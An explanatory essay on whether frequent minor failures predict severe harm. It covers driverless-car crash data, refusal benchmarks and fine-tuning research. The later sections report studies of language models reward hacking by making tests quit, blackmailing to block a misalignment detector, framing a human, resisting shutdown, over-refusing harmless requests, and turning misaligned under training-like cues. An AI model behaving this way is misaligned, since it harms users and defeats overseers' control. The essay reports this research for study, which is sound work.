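IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that companies must report crashes but not miles, and that only Waymo volunteers its mileage. Waymo also combines all versions of its software, because splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes for each one. This makes the overall estimate more precise, but a dangerous new version could go unnoticed among the hundreds of millions of miles driven by earlier versions.

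Crash counts without mileage can't answer the question either. Teoh and colleagues judged 35% of Cruise's crashes serious enough to report to the police, compared with 18% of Waymo's. Cruise may have had more serious crashes per mile, or just fewer trivial ones. A single severe event mattered more than either count. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road after the dragging incident, and Uber's programme had also ended after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018.

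### Near-misses and hard braking

Traffic engineers have long looked for events more frequent than crashes to count. One common measure is time to collision, the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second is two seconds from a collision. Engineers often treat anything below about 1.5 seconds as a near-miss. When two vehicles' paths cross, they also measure the time between one vehicle leaving the crossing point and the other reaching it. Hard braking is easier to record because it needs only a sensor in the car and a threshold.

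These measures predict crashes moderately well among human drivers. Guo and colleagues (2010) used data from 100 cars fitted with cameras and sensors in the Washington, D.C. area, which recorded 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes. Drivers who had more near-crashes also tended to have more crashes, and the two seemed to have similar causes. But most of the crashes were minor, so the study is much better evidence about those than about fatal crashes.

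Simons-Morton and colleagues (2012) followed 42 newly licensed teenagers for 18 months and found a correlation of 0.60 between sudden manoeuvres, such as hard braking and sharp turns, and a combined count of crashes and near-crashes. Drivers usually brake or swerve hard to escape a near-crash, so some of that correlation is automatic. As in the dispute over Heinrich's accident ratio, a link with minor events does not establish one with fatal events. Some researchers instead use extreme-value statistics to extrapolate from the closest near-misses to collisions.

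Both studies found associations by comparing people who drive differently. A developer who changes a car's software needs to know whether fewer near-misses will mean fewer serious crashes, and hard braking could be a poor guide to that. A person who often brakes hard may be noticing danger too late, but a driverless car may be right to brake hard when a child runs into the road. A developer could improve the measure by making the car brake more gently, but the car could then hit the child. Too much sudden braking is also dangerous, because the driver behind may not stop in time. Developers would have to compare software versions by their serious crashes as well as their braking, which takes many more miles than comparing braking alone.

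## Refusal benchmarks: what a policy-violation rate predicts

Language models also have a frequent failure that is easy to count, which is complying with a harmful request. Refusal benchmarks count these failures, and companies routinely cite the results when they release a model. Unlike Waymo's minor crashes, these failures don't come with a matching record of severe ones, so researchers have instead tested the weaker claim that models that do badly on one kind of harm also do badly on others.

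### From prompts to a percentage

A typical benchmark contains a few hundred prompts, sorted into categories such as fraud, self-harm and weapons. Reading all the responses would be slow, so a second language model, called the judge, usually marks each one pass or fail using written instructions. The violation rate is the share of responses marked as fails.

The judges in refusal benchmarks apply very different standards. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) studied five benchmarks whose harm categories all come from AI companies' usage policies. HarmEval's judge fails any response that raises an ethical concern, while JailbreakBench's fails only those with specific harmful details. ForbiddenQuestions' judge fails almost anything that looks like an answer. On the same 13 models, the average unsafe rate was 20% for JailbreakBench, 57% for HarmEval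 and 97% for ForbiddenQuestions. The judges explain much of this gap, though the prompts also differ. When the other four judges graded the responses to ForbiddenQuestions' prompts, the rate dropped to between 12% and 45%.

The number of prompts in each category also acts as an implicit severity weight. Suppose a benchmark has 500 prompts, of which 200 ask for adult content and 20 ask for help with biological weapons. A model that answers all 20 weapons requests and refuses everything else has a violation rate of 4%, the same as a model that answers only 20 of the adult-content requests.

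### Severity in 210 benchmarks

Few benchmarks try to correct this. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 166 (79%) relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled basis for the levels, such as earlier research, an industry standard or a usage policy. The other 22 relied on their designers' judgement or a language model's labels, or gave no reason. The reviewers coded the benchmarks by hand and describe their counts as indicative, but small errors would not change the overall result much.

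A graded scale doesn't necessarily weight harms by severity either. AIR 2024, a benchmark built from government regulations and company policies, scores harmful compliance 0, an ambiguous response 0.5 and a refusal 1. These scores measure how far the model complied, regardless of how harmful the request was. A scale from 1 to 5 can rank harms, but unless its designers explain the steps, nobody can tell whether a 5 is twice or a thousand times as bad as a 1.

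Yu and colleagues built a small benchmark to show how severity could be included. It tests how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental-health problems. Experts assigned weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1 to four levels that clinicians use to decide how urgently to act. The researchers also estimated how many teenagers use each chatbot. In scenarios about suicide attempts, a model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic each gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time, but the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for OpenAI's, mostly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The burden estimates depend on rough assumptions about use, and they are not counts of teenagers who came to harm.

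### Adjusting for how often people ask

Benchmark designers decide how many prompts to write in each category, so the mix may be nothing like what users request. Yu and colleagues propose a simple adjustment:

adjusted frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests in that category

They apply it to Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, using refusal rates from AIR 2024 and request shares from WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot conversations. The last column below is calculated from the formula.

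| Type of request | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Harmful responses per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence or extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

Two rows differ from the table in the paper's main text, which gives violence the refusal rate and result for sexual content, and vice versa. With those printed refusal rates, the formula gives about 1,500 harmful responses per million for violence and 9,000 for sexual content, but the printed results are 11,500 and 1,200. The printed result for violence also can't be right because only 7,900 of every million requests concern violence. A fuller table in the paper's appendix has the rates in the correct rows.

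After the adjustment, sexual content accounts for about 90% of the harmful responses in the table and self-harm for less than 0.1%, even though the refusal rates differ by less than 20 percentage points. An evaluator who relied on these shares alone would work almost entirely on sexual content. That would be the right priority only if a self-harm failure were less than about 1,050 times as bad as a sexual content failure. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the adjustment covers frequency and not severity. The adjustment also assumes that a model refuses real requests as often as it refuses the benchmark's prompts, most of which a language model wrote.

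To account for severity, they estimate what copyright lawsuits might cost a company that runs a chatbot. Attempts to trick GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, into violating copyright succeeded 0.6% of the time. They multiply this rate by the share of requests that are such attempts (about 1%), the chance that a complaint leads to a lawsuit (0.2%), 3.65 million requests a year and a typical award of $31,591. The result is about $14,000 a year, which they round to $10,000.

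But that award is the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, and an expected loss should use the ordinary average, which a few huge awards pull upwards. If awards follow a lognormal distribution with the spread that Yu and colleagues report, the average is about 13 times the midpoint, and the expected loss rises to roughly $180,000 a year at the same model failure rate. Even for a harm that courts value in dollars, most of the expected loss comes from rare, expensive cases.

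### Do models that fail one test fail others?

If all harmful responses came from a single weakness, a model's failure rate on requests for insults would predict its failure rate on requests about weapons. Researchers check this with factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden traits that could explain the correlations among many scores. If one factor explained all the variation among models, a single number would be enough to rank them on every test.

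The best evidence for a single weakness comes from tests made up only of harmful requests. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models in 61 configurations on 315 such requests, which covered 18 harm categories and were each given in ten languages. They collected ten responses per prompt, about 1.9 million in total. The largest factor accounted for 7.37 times as much variation as the next largest, well above the ratio of 3 they required to treat the data as having one factor. Models that refused one type of harmful request generally refused the others. This fits separate research that found that a single direction in a language model's internal activity largely controls whether it refuses.

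On a second set of prompts, XSafety, the ratio was only 3.31, which the researchers call borderline. One factor dominated the main test, but some prompts were much harder for models to refuse in a particular language than the general pattern predicted. These prompts more often concerned theft and weapons than abstract harms such as discrimination. A model's overall refusal score could therefore be a poor guide to how it handles a weapons request in Javanese.

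A single factor no longer explains the results when the tests are more varied. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses responses from 192 models to eight benchmarks with 5,255 prompts in total. Five of the benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests. The other three test whether models wrongly refuse harmless requests, how they handle health questions where harm depends on context, and whether they repeat common falsehoods.

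The researchers used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a student's ability and the difficulty of each exam question together. The chance that a model gives the safe response is

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

where θ is the model's level of safety, *b* is the prompt's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. If *a* is 2, a model one unit above the prompt's difficulty responds safely 88% of the time and a model one unit below it 12% of the time. If *a* is 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%, so the prompt reveals much less about which model is safer.

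Each model received a safety score on each benchmark. For the 134 models with complete data, one factor explained only 47% of the variation in these scores, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. Two of the refusal benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, had a correlation of 0.89, so a model's score on one was a good guide to its score on the other. But both had correlations of about −0.7 with the test of harmless requests, so models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The truthfulness and refusal factors were almost uncorrelated (0.01).

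A developer could therefore improve a model's refusal scores by making it refuse more requests of every kind, even those from people seeking help after an overdose.

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) went beyond refusal and tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, including flattery, deception, sabotage and resistance to being shut down. In many scenarios, a simulated user applies more pressure over several turns. A judge model scored the behaviour from 1 to 5. One component explained 60.2% of the variation and the next only 7.8%, and the average correlation between two behaviours was 0.54. In this sample, a model that flattered users was also more likely to deceive or manipulate them.

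Self-preservation was the exception, with a correlation of −0.113 with the general component. The scoring guide gives top marks to a model that supports keeping its own off switch, so a high score means accepting human control. Models that did better overall therefore did slightly worse on accepting shutdown. Petrova and Burden interpret the correlation the other way round, as showing less self-preserving behaviour in models with high general scores. The result is weak on either reading. With 24 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.49 to 0.30, so self-preservation may be unrelated to the other behaviours. Even then, a general score would not predict whether a model would resist shutdown, which is one of the behaviours most relevant to a catastrophic loss of control.

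### How grading affects the correlations

Some of the agreement between scores may come from the judge and not from the models. Khan and Hadfield-Menell had every judge from their five benchmarks grade the responses to every set of prompts, which gave 25 combinations. Each model answered each prompt once and all five judges graded that response, so chance variation in the responses could not explain differences between judges. Changing the judge typically shifted a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did (median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points versus 9.9). The pattern held for only 8 of the 13 models, and the researchers call it suggestive.

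Some models' rankings also depended on the combination. Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest, and two models deliberately modified to remove their refusals were always among the four least safe. But the ranking of one model fine-tuned for finance ranged over nine places out of 13. The benchmarks therefore gave consistent rankings for obviously safe or unsafe models, but not for those in the middle, where a buyer or regulator would most need help.

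They also compared how benchmarks ranked models within each harm category. The first column of figures shows how closely different benchmarks' rankings agreed for the same harm, and the second shows how closely one benchmark's ranking for that harm agreed with its rankings for other harms.

| Harm | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 0.85 | 0.84 |
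| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Physical harm | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Malware | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

If benchmarks measured the harms they are named for, the first figure should be clearly higher than the second. The two are about equal for fraud and physical harm. For privacy, the first is much lower, so a model's privacy ranking depends more on who grades it than on how it handles private information. Many of the disputed responses were borderline, such as an explanation of how data breaches happen that doesn't give step-by-step instructions.

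Mild failures might seem to predict severe ones only because the same judge graded both. If the judge tends to pass cautiously worded responses, a benchmark could show a strong correlation between violation rates on insult prompts and weapons prompts.

The grading method may also have shaped the three factors that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found. One factor, which they call contextual harm, links a health benchmark with AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests. The two seem to have little in common except that they are the only ones of the eight benchmarks graded by searching the response for set phrases. Zhang and colleagues and Petrova and Burden each used one main judge for all their responses, which could make different behaviours look more alike than they are. Both teams checked their judges against people and found good overall agreement, but in Petrova and Burden's check, the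 judge and the human raters often gave different reasons for marking a response down.

### How the choice of models affects the correlations

Correlations also depend on which models researchers include. Suppose ten ordinary models each fail about 10% of the prompts on two tests, with a standard deviation of five percentage points and no relationship between the tests. Researchers then add three models with their refusals removed, which fail 90% of the prompts on both tests. The correlation across all 13 models is about 0.98, and the rank correlation, which is less sensitive to extreme values, is still about 0.54. Yet among the ten models that a company might release, results on one test would not help predict results on the other.

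Several of the studies here have a milder form of this problem. The 61 configurations in the multilingual study were mostly the same 16 models with different randomness settings, so they provide much less independent evidence than 61 separate models would. The 24 models that Petrova and Burden tested had average scores from 2.92 to 4.66, and those from well-funded developers tended to do better on nearly everything. Among 19 of the models, general alignment correlated at 0.72 with a broad capability index. Some of the shared component may therefore reflect general competence, or how much each company spent on safety training overall.

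Shares of variation from different studies aren't directly comparable either. Zhang and colleagues simulated data with a single factor. With one response per prompt, the main component explained 24% of the variation, because chance differences between responses obscured the rest. With ten responses, it explained 73%. The 47% and 60.2% in the other two studies come from scores averaged over many prompts, so they contain less of this noise, but the amount still differs between them.

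Taking all this into account, the results conflict less than they first appear to. Models that refuse one harmful request tend to refuse others, at least when the requests are explicit and a single judge grades all the responses. Truthfulness is largely unrelated to refusal. There is too little evidence to tell whether models that refuse harmful requests are also more likely to accept shutdown.

### Why none of these studies measures severe harm

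All four studies compare grades given to text, and none followed what happened after a person read a response and acted on it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that reproducing a benchmark's score with fewer prompts doesn't show that the benchmark predicts safety in use, and Petrova and Burden list a comparison with incident reports and user complaints as future work.

The seriousness of a request's topic also doesn't determine how much harm a model's answer can do. A weak model may comply with every request for a weapon design and do no damage, because its designs don't work. Yu and colleagues point out that GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, can't produce the dangerous material that the company's GPT-5 can, so GPT-5 could be the greater risk even if it refuses far more often. Safety scores that rise with capability could therefore improve from one model to the next while the worst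 possible failure gets worse.

Some prompts in harm benchmarks aren't harmful. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to rate their 315 prompts and found that 45 were benign or mostly harmless. One asked how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card, yet refusing to answer it counts as a success.

The studies also compared existing models and did not test the effects of changing one. They therefore can't show whether changes that lower a model's violation rate also tend to reduce harm, and CAST, the heart-drug trial, showed that this kind of evidence is necessary.

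### Two ways to include severity

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched a Safety Index on 1 December 2026 that takes severity into account. According to its *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index starts with harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. The first areas covered include child safety, self-harm, offensive hacking, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The index leaves out bias, manipulation and political preference, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and privacy, where it depends heavily on context. Khan and Hadfield-Menell's results support that choice, since benchmarks disagreed most about privacy, political campaigning and hate.

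The index combines five evaluations, including one that checks whether refusals hold up against common tricks. Each harmful request is matched with harmless requests about the same type of harm, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get the best score. The score is a weighted average of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the answer rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. Artificial Analysis also tries to test what a determined person could use, so it runs models with downloadable weights without any separate safety filter and tests other models through their developers' own services.

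Testing only grave topics removes the most obvious problem with a violation rate, which is that mild violations such as swearing can outnumber severe ones such as help with weapons. But the score still depends only on whether the model refused. Two models that refused harmful requests equally often would score the same, even if one gave vague answers when it failed to refuse and the other gave working instructions.

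Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm, including whether a response makes harm more or less likely and "how severe that harm would be". The definition covers innocent requests as well as malicious ones. Anthropic's example is a user who asks for the right dose of a drug. If one model overstated the dose by a tenth and another by a factor of ten, a severity grade would distinguish the two errors, while a pass-or-fail grade would treat them as equal.

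Anthropic uses such evaluations to decide whether a model is ready to release and which safeguards it needs. To apply the definition, evaluators need a severity scale, and the review of 210 benchmarks suggests there are few good ones to copy. They also need a judge who can recognise a dangerous dose, which is harder than recognising a refusal. Two evaluators are more likely to agree on a Safety Index result, because the index's designers settled severity when they chose the topics, but Anthropic's approach is closer to the outcome that matters for decisions about release and safeguards.

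### What violation rates do well

Violation rates are still useful because they are highly repeatable when the prompts and judge stay the same. When Zhang and colleagues split their data in half, the models' safety scores from the two halves had a correlation of 0.995. A measure based on a handful of severe incidents would be much less repeatable.

Shared benchmarks also make fair comparison possible. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) ran the same five benchmarks on 24 prominent models because developers had been choosing their own. It cites a review that found 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers had used only 12 to evaluate leading models by March 2024. A company that picks its own tests can choose the ones its models do well on. A common test limits that freedom, even if it measures harm imperfectly.

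Violation rates are most useful for catching updates that accidentally make a model less safe. If the old version fails 2% of prompts and the new one fails 6%, a test of about 370 prompts per version has an 80% chance of detecting the change. Tests can be much shorter if each prompt is chosen based on how the model handled the previous ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten prompts chosen this way ranked models almost as the full benchmarks did, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94 on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and the harmless-request test. This cut the cost by 97% to 99%, so developers could test a model repeatedly during training, not just before release.

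A test of 40 prompts could also distinguish 99.5% of model pairs on at least one benchmark. In another experiment, the researchers secretly instructed models to be as cautious as possible throughout a test, and detected 84% of these runs by comparing the results with the models' earlier scores. An outside auditor could use the same method to detect unannounced changes to a company's model. The experiments don't show that the method would catch a model trained to evade detection.

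These short tests are least sensitive to the rarest failures. The method picks prompts by how much information they give about a model, which is proportional to *P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the chance of a safe response, and is highest when the model passes half the time. If two prompts separate models equally sharply, one that the model passes 99.9% of the time gives only about 1/250 as much information as one it passes half the time. Requests for help with mass-casualty weapons may well have pass rates that high, so a short test would tend to drop them and could miss an update that weakened only those refusals. Developers can guard against this by keeping a fixed set of the gravest requests in every test, although nearly all the responses will pass.

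## Fine-tuned models: when small misbehaviour predicts larger misbehaviour

Unlike the refusal studies, fine-tuning experiments can measure the effect of changing a model. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Researchers can use it to teach a model one minor kind of misbehaviour, then check whether it also behaves worse in other ways.

In the best-known experiment, from 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the assistant did not mention. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on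 a narrow kind of bad behaviour.

The flawed code alone did not seem to cause the broad misalignment. Betley's team trained another model on the same code, but had users ask for insecure examples for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. That model did not become broadly misaligned in their tests. They suggested that a model learns something about its own character from the original examples, in which only bad intentions explain the assistant's behaviour.

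One flawed piece of code usually does little damage, so the experiment by Betley's team seemed to show that a mild failure can warn of severe ones. However, the size of the effect depended on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the team picked afterwards because they elicited interesting behaviour. The rate was 6% on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance.

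### Which models it affects

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI confirmed and extended the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and each set of examples made it broadly misaligned. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice looked less alarming than absurdly wrong advice but caused slightly more misalignment.

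Wang and colleagues also found the effect after reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens those that earn a high score. When a model learned to cheat on real coding tasks, however, they found more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the insecure-code result in GPT-4o, then tested for it in 12 models with downloadable weights. They trained one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then compared how the two completed 240 neutral sentence openings, three times each. The insecure-code version was significantly worse in both training runs for only two of the 12 models, and in one run for three more. The two models affected in both runs had 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Across all 13 models, the correlation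 between size and the severity of the effect was 0.67.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) later fine-tuned eight open models on 13 sets of examples and found no clear relationship with model size. Their largest model had 70 billion parameters, so they did not test the range in which Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment. The two results are compatible, and neither supports treating insecure code as a general warning sign in small models.

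Domingues and colleagues also checked whether one misalignment rate can stand in for several kinds of bad behaviour. They measured eight, from flattery to help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and expressed each change as a share of the room left for it to get worse:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

For example, a rise from 60% to 80% is a shift of 0.5. Across the 104 combinations of model and training set, the rate on Betley's eight questions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the average shift, so it was a good guide to how much a model had changed overall.

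The general misalignment rate was a poorer guide to what had changed. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the two models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Google's Gemma 4 had an average shift of only 0.08, but its shift on deception was 0.43. Help with weapons shifted least, and no model's average on it exceeded 0.18. Someone worried about the mass-casualty harms in the legal thresholds would therefore learn little about them from the general rate.

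### Misalignment that appears late in training

Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model every few steps during training, which let them compare the small misbehaviour with the larger one as both developed. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, the alignment score stayed close to the secure-code version's until step 8 of 40, then fell sharply. By step 8, the model had already acquired 93% of its skill at writing insecure code.

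A tester who counted security flaws would have seen little difference between the model at step 8 and at step 40. Across all the models, progress at writing insecure code had an average correlation of just 0.07 with misalignment during training. Its correlation with untruthful answers was 0.62, perhaps because hiding a security flaw is closer to lying than to violence.

The researchers recommend stopping training early. In the seven runs that produced misalignment, the last safe copy had learned 93% of the task on average. But "safe" meant that a test found no statistically significant difference from the secure-code version, which is weaker than showing there was none. Given adversarial prompts, an early-stopped copy of one of the two most affected models behaved much like the fully trained copy.

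Early stopping also failed when the training examples were closer to the harm being measured. All 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, and stopping early never prevented this while keeping 90% of what the model had learned. Small and large misbehaviour were therefore much more closely linked for medical advice than for code.

### Reward hacking with permission

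Models can also pick up bad habits without any bad examples. One such habit is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task by exploiting a flaw in how it is graded. For example, a model asked to write a program might make the test software quit before it checks anything. Cheating on one coding exercise is a mild harm, but developers worry that a model that learns to cheat will do worse things.

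Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested this with Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta. They gave 103 coding problems incorrect test cases, so that an honest solution would fail. The instructions mentioned the available hacks, and reinforcement learning rewarded any program that passed. As a control, they trained other models on a version of the problems with the loopholes closed. They ran each condition five times.

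The researchers then measured misalignment as the average of ten scores. Eight came from conversations in which another AI model played out 101 scenarios designed to provoke bad behaviour. The other two came from staged office scenarios. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a system that detects misaligned AI. In the other, it could fabricate evidence that a human fund manager had broken the law, which would lead the firm to give its AI traders more money.

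Misalignment rose as the models began to hack, but not in runs where they never learned to hack. The rate of hacking therefore looks like a useful surrogate for worse misbehaviour.

Jose and Stastny then made one change, adding a line to the training instructions that described hacking as acceptable in this case. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) had introduced this technique, in which developers explicitly ask for the unwanted behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to learn it as a habit. The models still learned to hack, but their misalignment scores stayed very close to those of models that had never learned to hack.

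The instruction let models hack without becoming more misaligned, whereas before it, more hacking went with more misalignment. Anyone who judged the instruction by the hacking rate would have seen no benefit and might have rejected it. As with gamma interferon, the intervention helped in a way that the surrogate doesn't measure.

This result needs more support, because each condition had only five runs and the blackmail scenario contributed much of the effect. Without that scenario, ordinary hacking raised the average misalignment score only from 0.265 to 0.298. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports similar experiments at the UK AI Security Institute. Jose and Stastny say it found no measurable benefit from inoculation, but one of the institute's researchers cautioned that misalignment was too low, and the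 error bars too wide, to conclude much from that test.

### Training a model to approve of hacking

Jose and Stastny's main experiment gives firmer evidence that models can hack at the same rate but differ in how misaligned they are. They tested whether they could give a model the reassuring message in advance, instead of in the training instructions. They generated about 56,000 documents, such as invented magazine articles, that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws in tests. They trained Llama on these documents, then gave it the same coding exercises.

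The documents seemed to work, since the model spoke well of reward hacking even when questioners argued with it. Yet after it learned to hack, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to hack without the documents. A gap this clear would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Both groups ended up hacking on nearly every problem, so their hacking rates did not show this difference.

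Part of the gap existed before the model learned to hack, because reading the documents alone raised its score on the blackmail scenario from about 0 to 0.9. But the gap remains when that scenario is left out. On the other nine scores, learning to hack raised average misalignment by 0.134 in the models that had read the documents and by 0.033 in those that had not.

The model's stated opinion, a second possible surrogate, was also misleading. A developer who interviewed the model after it read the documents would have concluded that the inoculation worked.

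### Remedies that pass the standard test

Dubiński and colleagues found the opposite error, in which a test makes a remedy look better than it is. They examined three remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing the bad examples with good ones, training on good examples afterwards, and inoculation. In most runs, all three brought misalignment close to zero on Betley's usual questions. They then asked the same questions in a form that resembled the training data.

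The mixing experiment combined insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in different proportions. The cue was an instruction to fill in a template and format every answer as a Python string, with no mention of security and no harmful request. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

| Share of insecure code in training | GPT-4o, no cue | GPT-4o, cue | GPT-4.1, no cue | GPT-4.1, cue |
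|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. On the standard test, a GPT-4o model trained mostly on insecure code looked about as safe as one trained mostly on helpful conversations. With the cue, both gave bad answers to more than a fifth of the questions. Cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% reduced GPT-4o's rate of bad answers with the cue by only about a tenth.

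Both tests count the same kinds of bad answer, so this is not strictly a case of a mild harm failing to predict a severe one. The standard score is a surrogate for how the model will behave in use, where some requests will resemble the training data. Without any remedy, the score at least gave a warning. GPT-4o trained only on insecure code was misaligned in 20% of answers to ordinary prompts and 65% of answers to prompts that evoked coding. Mixing in good examples removed the warning from the standard score, but much of the misalignment on prompts that evoked coding remained.

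Repeating the test without the cue would not have helped. At a misalignment rate of 22.3%, about a dozen answers with the cue give a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer, while thousands without it might show almost none. If one real request in 1,000 carried a cue that produced misaligned answers 25% of the time, the model would still give 250 misaligned answers per million requests.

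The cue does not have to involve code. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when it was asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry.

Anthropic found a similar gap in a more realistic setting. According to Dubiński and colleagues, its researchers took models that had learned to reward hack and gave them ordinary safety training based on chat conversations. Misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent, using software tools to carry out tasks.

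### Predicting which prompts bring it back

If developers knew which prompts were risky, they could add them to the test. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to estimate this before training. A language model represents each prompt internally as a long list of numbers, and prompts it treats as similar have similar lists. Li and colleagues averaged the lists for the training prompts and measured how far the list for each of 822 test prompts was from that average.

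The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the average rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the harmfulness of the answer was −0.73. For the original models it was only −0.07, so the pattern came from the fine-tuning. Predictions for single prompts would be less accurate, because the researchers averaged their results over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported results from the part of each model where the correlation was strongest.

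This could help a developer who has the training data, but an outside tester usually doesn't. Some cues are also hard to guess. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner, with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a prompt like this, most of the models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler, but they often did when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

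Inoculation may work partly by tying the bad behaviour to the training prompt. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke report that even an arbitrary fixed prompt can have this effect, because the model learns to show a trait only when that prompt is present. They warn that researchers can misread results if a remedy also changes how much the test differs from training. Jose and Stastny's inoculated models may likewise have scored well partly because the test scenarios lacked the line that permitted hacking.

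### Objections to these experiments

Critics can fairly object that researchers set out to make these models misbehave. A sensible developer would not train a model on 6,000 insecure programs, and the rates in these experiments don't measure how often released models misbehave. Incidents involving released models are better evidence of that. Results from more natural training also suggest a weaker link between small and larger misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues found no broad misalignment from hacking on real coding tasks. They also found that training on flawed text written by people caused broad misalignment only when the model was already slightly misaligned or became slightly incoherent.

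But these experiments, like the heart-drug trial, are useful for judging a surrogate because they make deliberate changes. The remedies are also realistic, since developers routinely mix data from many sources and add safety training at the end, and Anthropic has begun using inoculation when training its Claude models.

A more serious weakness is that the severe behaviour was simulated. Nobody lost money, and the colleague whom Llama framed did not exist. Many answers that count as misaligned, such as a wish to rule the world, would harm nobody even if a real user read them. Critics have called the blackmail scenario unrealistic, and a model might behave differently if its actions had real consequences. In effect, the experiments compare one surrogate with another that is somewhat closer to severe harm.

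Even a perfect correlation between hacking and simulated blackmail would not show that hacking predicts real crimes. Relying on simulated harms weakens the negative results less. If a measure stops tracking a simulated harm after a one-line change to the training instructions, developers have little reason to assume that it would keep tracking a real one.

Dubiński and colleagues point out that the remedies also reduced misalignment when the cue was present. With a coding cue, GPT-4o's misalignment rate was 65% after training on insecure code alone and 25% when a tenth of the examples were helpful conversations. If the cues in the two experiments were comparable, that is a reduction of about three-fifths. Training on 10,000 good examples afterwards left a rate of 0.41% with the cue.

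Inoculation has a more mixed record. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that inoculation cut misalignment in three small models from about 7% to 0.3% or less, and that some protection remained when the test included the inoculation prompt. Inoculation also left less conditional misalignment when training was more like that of commercial models. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, the inoculation prompt later produced misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, but 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them.

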